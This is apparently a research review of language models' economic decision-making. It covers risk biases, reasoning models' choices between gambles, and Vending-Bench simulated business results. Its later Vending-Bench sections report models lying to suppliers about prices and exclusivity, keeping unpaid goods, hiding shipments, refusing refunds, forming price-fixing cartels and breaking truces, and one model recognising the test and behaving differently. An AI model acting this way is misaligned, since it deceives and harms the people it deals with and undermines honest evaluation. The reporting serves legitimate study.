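Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures. The first is that advanced models rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of tuning that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. This might teach models human preferences as well as politeness. All twelve models had some of this training, so the conjecture can be right only if the larger and newer ones had more of it or learned more from it.

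*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. It found stronger biases in tuned models, including a stronger certainty effect. But one of those models, Flan-T5, was tuned on worked examples of tasks, not on human ratings, so the cause may be tuning in general.

A later experiment suggests that even tuning has a minor effect. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own tuning data and on each other's. They measured 32 biases. Models with the same initial training had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. This is good evidence that much of the pattern exists before tuning, at least in small models. The experiment didn't include human feedback, so that could still have an effect.

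Comparing models before and after full tuning gives mixed results. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 such pairs to predict people's choices. In games played once, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, contrary to the conjecture. When people chose between lotteries, the tuned model predicted their choices better in 62 of 90 pairs, which is consistent with the conjecture. But people often choose the lottery with the higher expected value, so a model that predicts their choices better may not have a more human-like bias.

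Tuning can change how much risk a model takes. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, trained five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest, and found that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2 to 8%. Such caution can explain only part of the result, because it would make a model refuse the $110 bet, which counts as human-like, but also take the sure option in both halves of the paired gamble, which counts as rational.

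Larger models may become more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences because they imitate their training text more closely. Published discussions of the belief questions usually give the correct answer, while discussions of the preference questions tend to focus on what most people chose. This is a guess, but it would explain both results without assuming that human feedback plays a special role.

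### Do more data and computation improve beliefs?

The second conjecture is that larger models, with more training data and computing power, are better at finding statistical truths. The forecasting experiment fits this, but some later results on reasoning do not. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions correctly as new information arrives. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time when the information agreed with its earlier conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when it disagreed. The smaller GPT-5-mini did better in the second case, at 20%. For Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning cut the gap between the two cases from 67 percentage points to less than one, so reasoning made far more difference here than size did.

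Better models' mistakes can also be more human-like without being more frequent. Across 38 models, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a larger share of stronger models' logical errors matched those a psychological theory predicts for people. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.4.

### The same biases in newer models

Models that answer at once still show framing effects, meaning that their answers change with how a choice is described. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick without reasoning. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost, or the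 equivalent for money and property, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found reasoning models largely unaffected by such wording.

In the one clear pair, the larger model had the smaller framing gap, at 41 points for GPT-4o and 60 for GPT-4o-mini. The options in the scenario about lives are again worth the same on average. When GPT-4.1 could read up to four cards with further details, its gap fell from 62 points to 4. Most of those details counted against the gamble, so the model may have become more cautious rather than less sensitive to wording.

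When one option is clearly worth more, recent models mostly choose it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% when it had the lower. All the models tested weighed losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, while people weigh them about twice as heavily. When the options had equal expected value, most models preferred the sure one.

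Tak and colleagues came closest to repeating the preference questions on a reasoning model. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion and weighted outcomes almost in proportion to their probabilities, so two of the biases that Bini and colleagues tested had largely disappeared. But it still strongly preferred bets with known odds to equally good bets with unknown odds. The urn question, which tests the same preference, was the only one on which all four of the larger models from 2023 and 2024 gave the human-like answer every time.

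## Reasoning models and conversational models choosing between gambles

None of the twelve models in Bini and colleagues' experiment was a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues compared reasoning and conversational models by giving 20 language models and 360 paid American participants the same choices between gambles. Of the models, only the reasoning ones chose much like an expected-value maximiser. But all the commercial models chose less like one when they had to work out the odds from a list of past outcomes, which is closer to how a business learns them.

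### Three pairs of gambles

The experiment uses only three pairs of gambles. They resemble well-known pairs from psychology, but the researchers changed the numbers to make models less likely to answer from memory.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
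| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

An expected-value maximiser chooses A in the first two pairs and B in the third. Each pair also has a version where the sums are losses, which reverses the maximiser's choices.

Some prompts stated the odds. Others showed a history for each option, a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs that the researchers had drawn at random using the same odds. A 70% chance of $100, for example, might appear as fifteen payoffs of $100 and five of $0.

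The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for three kinds of answer: the letter alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions per model, 288 of them with histories, and each model answered every question ten times. Each human participant answered six questions.

### Two clusters

Ge and colleagues calculated how often a model chose a given option on each question, then correlated these shares across all the questions with the maximiser's, which are always 0% or 100%. A correlation of 1 means the model's shares rise and fall exactly with the maximiser's, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

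The commercial reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, all had correlations below 0.5, and the correlation for people was 0.14. The reasoning models' answers also varied much less with order or wording. No model was much like people, though Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest, at 0.42.

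The researchers say the low figure for people is probably due to the gambles selected for the study, which bring out the ways people depart from expected value. The figure doesn't show that people make worse decisions than chatbots, since someone who takes the sure $3,500 in the second pair may simply be cautious.

A correlation also doesn't measure how often a model chooses the better option. A model that chose it 60% of the time on every question would have a perfect correlation of 1. This matters little here because all the models were fairly decisive. The small number of gambles is a bigger problem. With stated odds there are only six different questions, so a model that always got five right and always missed the sixth would have a correlation of 0.71.

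Those six questions also can't show that a model is exactly neutral towards risk. Suppose an agent's utility is the payoff raised to some power, with losses as the mirror image of gains. A power of 1 means indifference to risk, a lower power means caution with gains, and a higher one means risk-seeking. Any power between about 0.74 and 1.23 produces the same six answers as the maximiser, and so a perfect score. That range includes an agent with a power of 0.75, which would sell an even chance of $100 for $40, and one with a power of 1.2, which would want at least $56.

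The histories give better evidence on this point because the random lists contain many different frequencies. When Ge and colleagues fitted a formula from prospect theory to the choices from histories, the power was between 0.98 and 1.01 for all three commercial reasoning models, so these models seem close to risk-neutral.

### Does mathematical training make the difference?

The commercial pairs differ in more than reasoning, so the best evidence about causes comes from open models. The table shows how decisive each model was when the odds were stated, according to the fitted formula. The first number is for gains and the second for losses. At 0.01, the lowest value the researchers allowed, choices are close to random. At 1,000, the highest, even a tiny difference in value determines the choice.

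| Family and size | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

In every pair, the reasoning version was far more decisive, and its choices were closer to the maximiser's. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5 is specialised in mathematics. Ge and colleagues therefore conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two clusters.

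The Olmo pair complicates this conclusion. The Allen Institute for AI built the conversational version from an early stage of the reasoning version, after that model had learned to imitate worked examples of reasoning. At that stage, the model's decisiveness was 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. After further training on conversational examples, it fell to 309 for gains and 130 for losses. So a model can go through much of the mathematical training and still choose like a conversational model. The conversational Olmo may have lost the habit of working through a problem before answering, rather than the ability to solve it.

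Some evidence also counts against a general benefit from mathematical training. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, had six small open models choose between randomly generated gambles, then found the utility function that best predicted each model's choices. Each model's best function predicted 94% of choices for the conversational Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 74% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 60% for a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

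Some of these gambles had equal expected values, and we can't predict how a model that maximises expected value will choose between those. Wang and colleagues also seem to have used a version of the mathematical Qwen without the final tuning that Ge and colleagues' version had. These differences could explain the result for Qwen. They explain the Llama model's result less convincingly, because the best utility function predicted that model's choices only slightly better than a coin toss.

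Ge and colleagues found that larger open models were generally closer than smaller ones to both the maximiser and people. But when the odds were stated, the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 were equally decisive at 7 and 32 billion parameters, because both had reached the maximum. The conversational Qwen models scored almost the same at 7 and 30 billion, even though the larger one was also a generation newer. Reasoning training made a much bigger difference than either of these increases in size.

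This seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models answered preference questions less rationally. One reason may be that a maximiser would be indifferent between the options in half of their questions, while every choice between gambles here has a better option. A tendency to give human-like answers when the options are equally good would lower scores in their experiment but not in this one.

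### Reading the odds from a history

When histories replaced stated odds, every commercial model became less like the maximiser and more like people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only slightly, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved further, and the conversational models moved a long way. The fitted decisiveness, again for gains and then losses, shows the difference:

| | Stated odds | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 |
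| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 / 244 | 4.8 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 / 42 | 2.6 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |
| People | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 |

Ge and colleagues warn against treating these estimates as precise, and GPT-4.1's jump from random choices about losses to random choices about gains may be a quirk of the fitting. But the overall gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss. With histories, the reasoning models in the table all have estimates of at least 100, while the conversational models have estimates of 39 or less. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose as if they liked risk, with fitted powers above 1.5.

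People, by contrast, became more like the maximiser when they saw histories, which accounts for some of the models' increased similarity to people.

Bad luck in the lists probably does not explain the models' decline. With only 20 payoffs per option, chance would put the worse gamble of the first pair ahead almost half the time. A model that read such a list correctly would then be marked wrong if the benchmark were based on the hidden odds. But the formula fitted to GPT-5.1's choices is almost exactly risk-neutral and has a correlation of 0.98 with those choices, which would be very unlikely unless the researchers had calculated expected values from the lists themselves.

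The length of the lists doesn't explain the decline either. Even a list of 100 payoffs is far shorter than the text these models can read at once, and many models' choices were closer to the maximiser's with 100 payoffs than with 20. We would expect the opposite if their main difficulty were counting, since a longer list gives them more to count.

Among the open models, even the reasoning versions mostly moved far from the maximiser, although the larger ones stayed closer to it. The most striking case is the mathematical version of Qwen2.5. Its mathematical training had given it a nearly perfect score on stated odds, but it lost most of that advantage when it had to work out the same odds from a list. Its decisiveness fell from 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses to 7 and 0.82, similar to the conversational models.

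On histories, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model had a decisiveness of only 22 for gains and 11 for losses after it was trained to imitate worked examples. These figures rose to 1,000 and 824 after the next stage, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers saw no systematic effect from the later stages overall, but the second stage seems to have made this model much more decisive on this task.

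Learning from these lists is still much easier than learning about a market. Each option has the same number of past payoffs, the odds never change, and the information is free. In AutoVend, a simulated vending business discussed later, the agent has to infer demand from sales that depend on its own stocking decisions. A model that has trouble with a clean list of 20 payoffs will probably have more trouble inferring demand this way.

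### Thinking and the axioms

Tak and colleagues tested whether models satisfied the four axioms of expected utility. Models that thought before answering passed more often than those that didn't, across several model families and sizes. The researchers call the use of non-thinking models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded" because these models often fail even such basic tests.

The prompts for two of the axioms told the model to maximise its monetary gain, but those in a separate test did not. In that test, the model chose between a sure sum, from $10 to $100, and a gamble whose average payout was 5 to 15% higher or lower. For example, it might choose between $20 for certain and a 40% chance of $55, which pays $22 on average.

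With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B changed sharply from the sure sum to the gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value. It therefore maximised expected value by default, even when the two options were close. Models without thinking often gambled at about the same rate whatever the gamble was worth.

But this default was easy to change, so Qwen3-4B evidently did not maximise money reliably. When prompted to act as though it were afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more. When prompted to act angry, it took more gambles, including bad ones.

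Thinking also left some problems unsolved. Qwen3-4B stated lower prices for selling objects than for buying them. A trader could exploit this by buying an object from the model at its selling price and selling it back at its buying price. Other thinking models had a similar tendency. Qwen3-4B also required less compensation for a longer wait than for a shorter one, although the larger Qwen3-8B got this right.

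A model can answer the gamble questions with a standard formula, but no such formula exists for valuing an object it already owns. Thinking may therefore help most when the model can turn the question into a calculation.

### Choices in a single token

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* seems to weaken the case against models that answer immediately. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, chose between investment portfolios without thinking first, each answering with a single token. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies.

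When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. When researchers gradually improved a portfolio that a model had rejected, the model's preference changed as it should. The models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring portfolio A to B, B to C, and C to A. On the test for this, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86 and the other eleven models scored between 0.96 and 1.

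All twelve models were averse to risk. The experimenters summarised their preferences with the formula

value = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

where a higher β means more caution. The estimates ranged from 0.003 for the Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio that returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The break-even β is about 0.0064, so by the formula four of the twelve models would choose the safer portfolio and eight the riskier one. None of these choices is a mistake.

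The models did much worse when the options gave them little reason to prefer one. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one position on the menu. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other. In the seven open models, position never determined the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. It determined 14% of choices between a portfolio with a higher return and one with lower risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios of almost equal value.

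This helps explain the disagreement with Tak and colleagues. They count an answer as a failure if it changes with the order of the options, whereas the portfolio experiment mostly averages over both orders before testing for consistency. The portfolio experiment's prompt also supplied the expected values, so its models didn't have to calculate them. A conversational model can apparently rank portfolios sensibly when it has the relevant numbers, but often does badly when it has to calculate them first.

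The experimenters also asked four of the open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. All four became more decisive, but the order of the options also affected their choices more. Risk aversion fell in two and rose in the other two. The experimenters class all twelve of their models as non-thinking, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning models are largely indifferent to order. It does suggest that writing out an explanation isn't enough to make a model indifferent to order, and that reasoning doesn't always lead to risk neutrality.

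Model size had no clear effect on risk aversion. Llama 3.1 was less risk-averse at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but Qwen3 was about equally risk-averse at 8 and 14 billion. In both families, the larger version was more decisive.

### Have the models only learned to calculate expected values?

The simplest explanation of these results is that reasoning models calculate the expected value of each option and choose the larger. This would also make them insensitive to order and wording, because neither changes the result. It also fits the pattern across the experiments, in which conversational models are fairly consistent when the prompt supplies expected returns, less consistent when they have to multiply payoffs by odds, and even less so when they first have to work out the odds.

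One objection is that the models in Ge and colleagues' experiment chose the option with the highest expected value without being asked to, and deciding what to calculate is part of making a good decision. But textbook exercises about gambles usually ask for expected values, so a model could learn that standard along with the arithmetic. A prompt about fear easily made the models switch to a different standard, which suggests that maximizing expected value is more of a habit than a goal.

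Asking conversational models for a one-sentence explanation brought most of them closer to the maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that gain. This may mean that arithmetic is not the whole difference between conversational and reasoning models. The researchers suggest that models without mathematical training just become wordier. However, the prompt asked for the letter "plus" an explanation, so a model that wrote the letter first would have calculated too late to change its choice. The experiment did not separate the effects of explaining before and after choosing.

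A better test would show the expected values beside the gambles. If conversational models then chose like reasoning models, calculation would explain most of the difference between them. If they still chose by the order of the options or took the safer one, the two kinds of model would differ in more than calculation. None of these experiments did this with gambles. The portfolio experiment supplied expected returns but included no reasoning models.

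I think arithmetic probably explains most of the gain on stated odds. That gain is still useful, because a business constantly has to compare costs with likely revenues. But the mathematical Qwen model did much worse on histories, which shows that a model can be good at using stated odds without being very good at working out the odds itself.

### Is risk neutrality the right standard?

A model that calculates perfectly isn't necessarily more rational than one that takes the safer option. The axioms don't restrict which objective an agent pursues, as Andrews points out, so a consistently cautious model could satisfy them all and still have a low correlation with the expected-value maximiser.

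The portfolio experiment shows that a developer can also choose a model's attitude to risk. The experimenters trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045 and another towards 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral. On new portfolios, the two models had estimated values of 0.0046 and 0.00009. Whether either attitude is appropriate depends on whose money the model manages.

The right choice also depends on how much money the chooser already has. Suppose, as in Bernoulli's example, that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Someone with more than about $2,400 should take the 80% chance of $5,000 over the sure $3,500, so the maximiser's choice is reasonable for most people. But an agent running a small business with $500 in the bank should take the sure $3,500. The prompts in this experiment didn't mention the chooser's existing wealth, so a model could get a perfect score without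 considering it.

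## Running a simulated vending machine for a year: Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives a language model a business with $500, one vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The best models now finish with over $15,000. In February 2025, seven of the nine models tested ended with a business worth less than $600 on average.

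This is a large but uneven improvement. Some newer or more expensive models earn less than their predecessors, and extra thinking didn't help either of the two models that Andon Labs tested at several effort settings. Part of the money also comes from lying to suppliers.

### How the simulation works

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the machine stands on a street in San Francisco, and the location costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year. An agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days. If it then fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the simulation ends early.

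The agent has to repeat a cycle to earn anything. It searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them to ask what they sell, negotiates the price and pays for an order. The goods arrive at a storage room some days later. The agent then moves them into the machine, sets their prices and collects the cash. It also has to decide how to respond when customers email to demand refunds.

In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), GPT-4o gave each product a reference price, usual daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The program used these numbers to calculate sales, adjusted the result for the day of the week, season, weather and variety of goods in the machine, and added random noise. The agent could see what it sold but not the numbers used in the calculation.

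Suppose a drink usually sells six cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of 1.5. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, cuts average sales by 15%, to 5.1 cans a day. If each can costs the agent $1, its daily profit rises from $6.00 to $6.12. But if the agent finds a supplier that charges $0.50, the same price rise cuts daily profit from $9.00 to $8.67. The best price depends on what the agent pays for its stock, and finding the cheaper supplier raises profit far more than getting the price exactly right.

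The agent must keep making such decisions for 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to a slide from a talk by the lab, posted by AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide.

### The 2025 original

Backlund and Petersson ran most models five times. They stopped each run after 2,000 messages. Of the four main models, o3-mini got furthest, but it reached only day 222. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task played for five hours.

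| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, did so in four of five. Much of the gain was in unsold stock, and only one of these ten runs ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In the Sonnet run with the highest net worth, the model kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

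Every model also had runs that collapsed, usually after the same small mistake. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models often abandoned the business instead. In one run, Sonnet declared the company closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the model started describing its actions in words instead of using the tools, and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages.

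The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes, but the length of this text probably wasn't the main cause of the collapses. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped, and the correlation across the nine models was only 0.17. Sonnet's sales lasted an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did better with a smaller memory than with a larger one. Forgetting could still have contributed, because a model can lose an important fact at any time after its memory fills up.

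Larger models did not consistently do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than the smaller Haiku, but GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro finished only $22 ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash. These comparisons can depend on a single run. Four of Flash's five runs failed within days without selling anything, and the fifth earned enough to lift its average above $500.

o3-mini beat both GPT-4o models from the same company, which is some weak evidence that reasoning training helps. But it was the only reasoning model in the experiment, and there was no matched conversational model to compare it with.

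### What version 2 changed

Andon Labs made the business harder to run in version 2, partly based on problems it had running real vending machines. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, and a reliable supplier may go out of business. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders to help it handle these problems.

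The model is now scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, and its instructions include this rule. Hoarding stock, as Sonnet did in its most valuable run, would therefore lower the score.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, mentions two more conditions in the instructions. The model's context holds at most 69,000 tokens, with older text trimmed automatically, and its output tokens cost $100 per million.

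### The current leaderboard

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Most of the other figures below come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its report *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The figures are a selection, and most of the averages cover five or six runs. The ± figures are the leaderboard's measure of spread.

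| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

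Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, nearly four times as much as Gemini 4 Carbon made. But the designers know how their simulation works, so a person new to it might make much less. The one person who played the original version finished behind two of the models.

In September, the lab fitted a straight line through the successive record scores and found a rise of $822 a month. The line fits closely, with an R² of 0.95. But records can only go up, and the line leaves out every new model that did worse than an older one.

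### Newer models against older ones

Within most families, newer versions have made more money:

| Family | Average final balance, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT | 5.3-Codex $5,940; 5.4 $6,144; 5.5 $7,524; 5.6 Sol $9,619; 6 Sol $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3 $35; 4.5 $3,887; 4.6 $9,047; 4.7 $10,537 |
| GLM | 5.1 $5,634; 5.2 $8,314; 5.3 $8,164 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6 $8,018; 4.7 $10,937; 5 $11,182; 5.5 $9,235 |

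The Opus models are the main exception. Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. Opus 5 then set a new high for the family, and Opus 5.5 finished $1,947 lower. That drop could be chance, because it is smaller than the ± $2,094 on Opus 5's average. The gaps between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 ($245) and between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 ($150) are even weaker evidence of a real difference. Opus 4.8's poor result is harder to dismiss as chance, because the lab found specific causes in the records of its runs.

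Like other comparisons between generations, these series show that models improved but not why.

### More expensive models against cheaper ones

Pairs from the same generation are better evidence about size, assuming that the more expensive model is the larger one. In three such pairs, it earned more:

- GPT-5.6 Sol made 31% more than GPT-5.6 Terra.
- Claude Opus 4.6 made 11% more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged $7,204.
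- GPT-6 Astra made 8% more than GPT-6 Sol.

Only the gap between the GPT-5.6 models is clearly larger than the spread between runs. Sol earned 93% as much as Astra, and a simulated year costs $104 in OpenAI fees with Sol, compared with $810 with Astra. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol brought a gain of 50%, much larger than Astra's lead over Sol.

Anthropic's Fable models, a tier above Opus, do not fit this pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 made less than the older Opus 4.7, even though it set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another Andon Labs benchmark. Fable 5.1 made less than half as much as Opus 5. Fable 5.2 was about level with Opus 5.5 and came only twelfth on the November leaderboard.

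### More thinking did not help

Most of the recent models in these tables are reasoning models. Judging by Ge and colleagues' experiment, they would probably all choose much like an expected-value maximiser if the prompt stated the odds. Yet their final balances differ by thousands of dollars, so most of that variation must come from other skills.

Opus 4.8 gives the clearest evidence about reasoning effort, because Andon Labs ran the same model at two settings. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model did much better at "High" than at "Max", the higher setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At Max, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. This filled the context sooner, so the harness had to compress earlier history more than twice as often. The lab suspects that the model lost useful information each time.

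This explanation is plausible, but it needs reconciling with the 2025 result that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Perhaps GPT-4o mini used long texts badly, while Opus 4.8 could have used the details it lost. A simpler cause may also be the charge for reasoning tokens. If the simulation charges $100 per million, every extra 10 million tokens take $1,000 from the balance. A run at a high setting with a larger context and no token charge would help separate the two explanations.

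Fable 5's runs fell in roughly the same range at every effort setting, well below Opus 4.7. The loss from extra thinking may therefore be particular to Opus 4.8, but neither model's results provide evidence that thinking longer before each action makes the business more profitable. These comparisons also don't show what reasoning training contributes, since both models had already gone through it.

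### What the profitable runs have in common

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get good prices on their products, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers.

Opus 4.8 made several mistakes that didn't involve difficult calculations. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices roughly twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left the machine mostly empty while rewriting the same strategy document around 100 times per run.

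Fable 5.2 had a different problem. According to 新智元, Andon Labs found that the model recognised the test and even recalled the published description of how the simulation handles demand. Knowing that each product has a reference price and an elasticity should have helped, but the model also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as part of the test. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also remembered earlier events poorly.

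The suspicion was partly justified, because the benchmark's public description warns of dishonest suppliers and refund demands. Andon Labs thinks excessive caution only partly explains the low score. Still, a model that spends the year guessing what the examiner wants may behave differently in a real shop, so its balance could understate its business skill.

### Lying to suppliers

A model can get a good price by lying rather than by bargaining well. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. It didn't get the discount, but it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

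Models can misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. By this standard, all three models the lab tested in September lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the lab had caught doing so, and it also kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

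The gains can be large. According to Claude World's summary of the lab's report, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It was buying from competitors, and ordered from that supplier only once more. For the drink in the earlier example, a 40% discount on the $1 cost would raise the daily profit from $6.00 to $8.40. By Opus 4.6's own account, refusing to pay refunds also saved it hundreds of dollars over the year.

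However, dishonesty doesn't explain the ranking. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it made more money than GPT-6 Sol. Fable 5 lied about a competing quote and did poorly. Opus 4.8 scored low and showed none of the deception the lab had seen in other recent Claude models. But its losses came mainly from scams, bad haggling and empty shelves, so its score is weak evidence that honesty reduces earnings. The lab could measure how much lying adds to earnings by running the same model with and without an instruction not to deceive anyone and comparing the balances.

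A profitable lie is rational by the benchmark's standard, because the score depends only on money. The simulation ends after a year, so any losses a ruined reputation would cause after that don't count. The owner of a real business would have to deal with angry suppliers and perhaps lawsuits. The simulated suppliers may also be easier to fool than real ones, since a language model wrote their replies in the original version.

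### Competition and price-fixing in the Arena

Price-fixing cannot have raised any of the scores above, because the agent in the solo version has no rivals to collude with. Price-fixing does matter in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own money.

Price wars make this version less profitable. In four games between the three models tested in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, each less than it had made alone. Sol won three of the games. None of the models colluded, although Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times.

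Earlier Claude models often tried to escape the price wars by fixing prices. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Opus 4.8 accepted an offer to collude and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

The models sometimes broke these agreements. In one game described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games.

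An agent that raises its balance by agreeing with every other seller to charge $3 for water has not become better at forecasting demand or choosing stock. Proposing a price floor and then undercutting it does take some skill at predicting what rivals will do, and it can be a clever strategy for a firm that cares only about this year's profit.

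## Twenty vending machines against a textbook stocking rule: AutoVend

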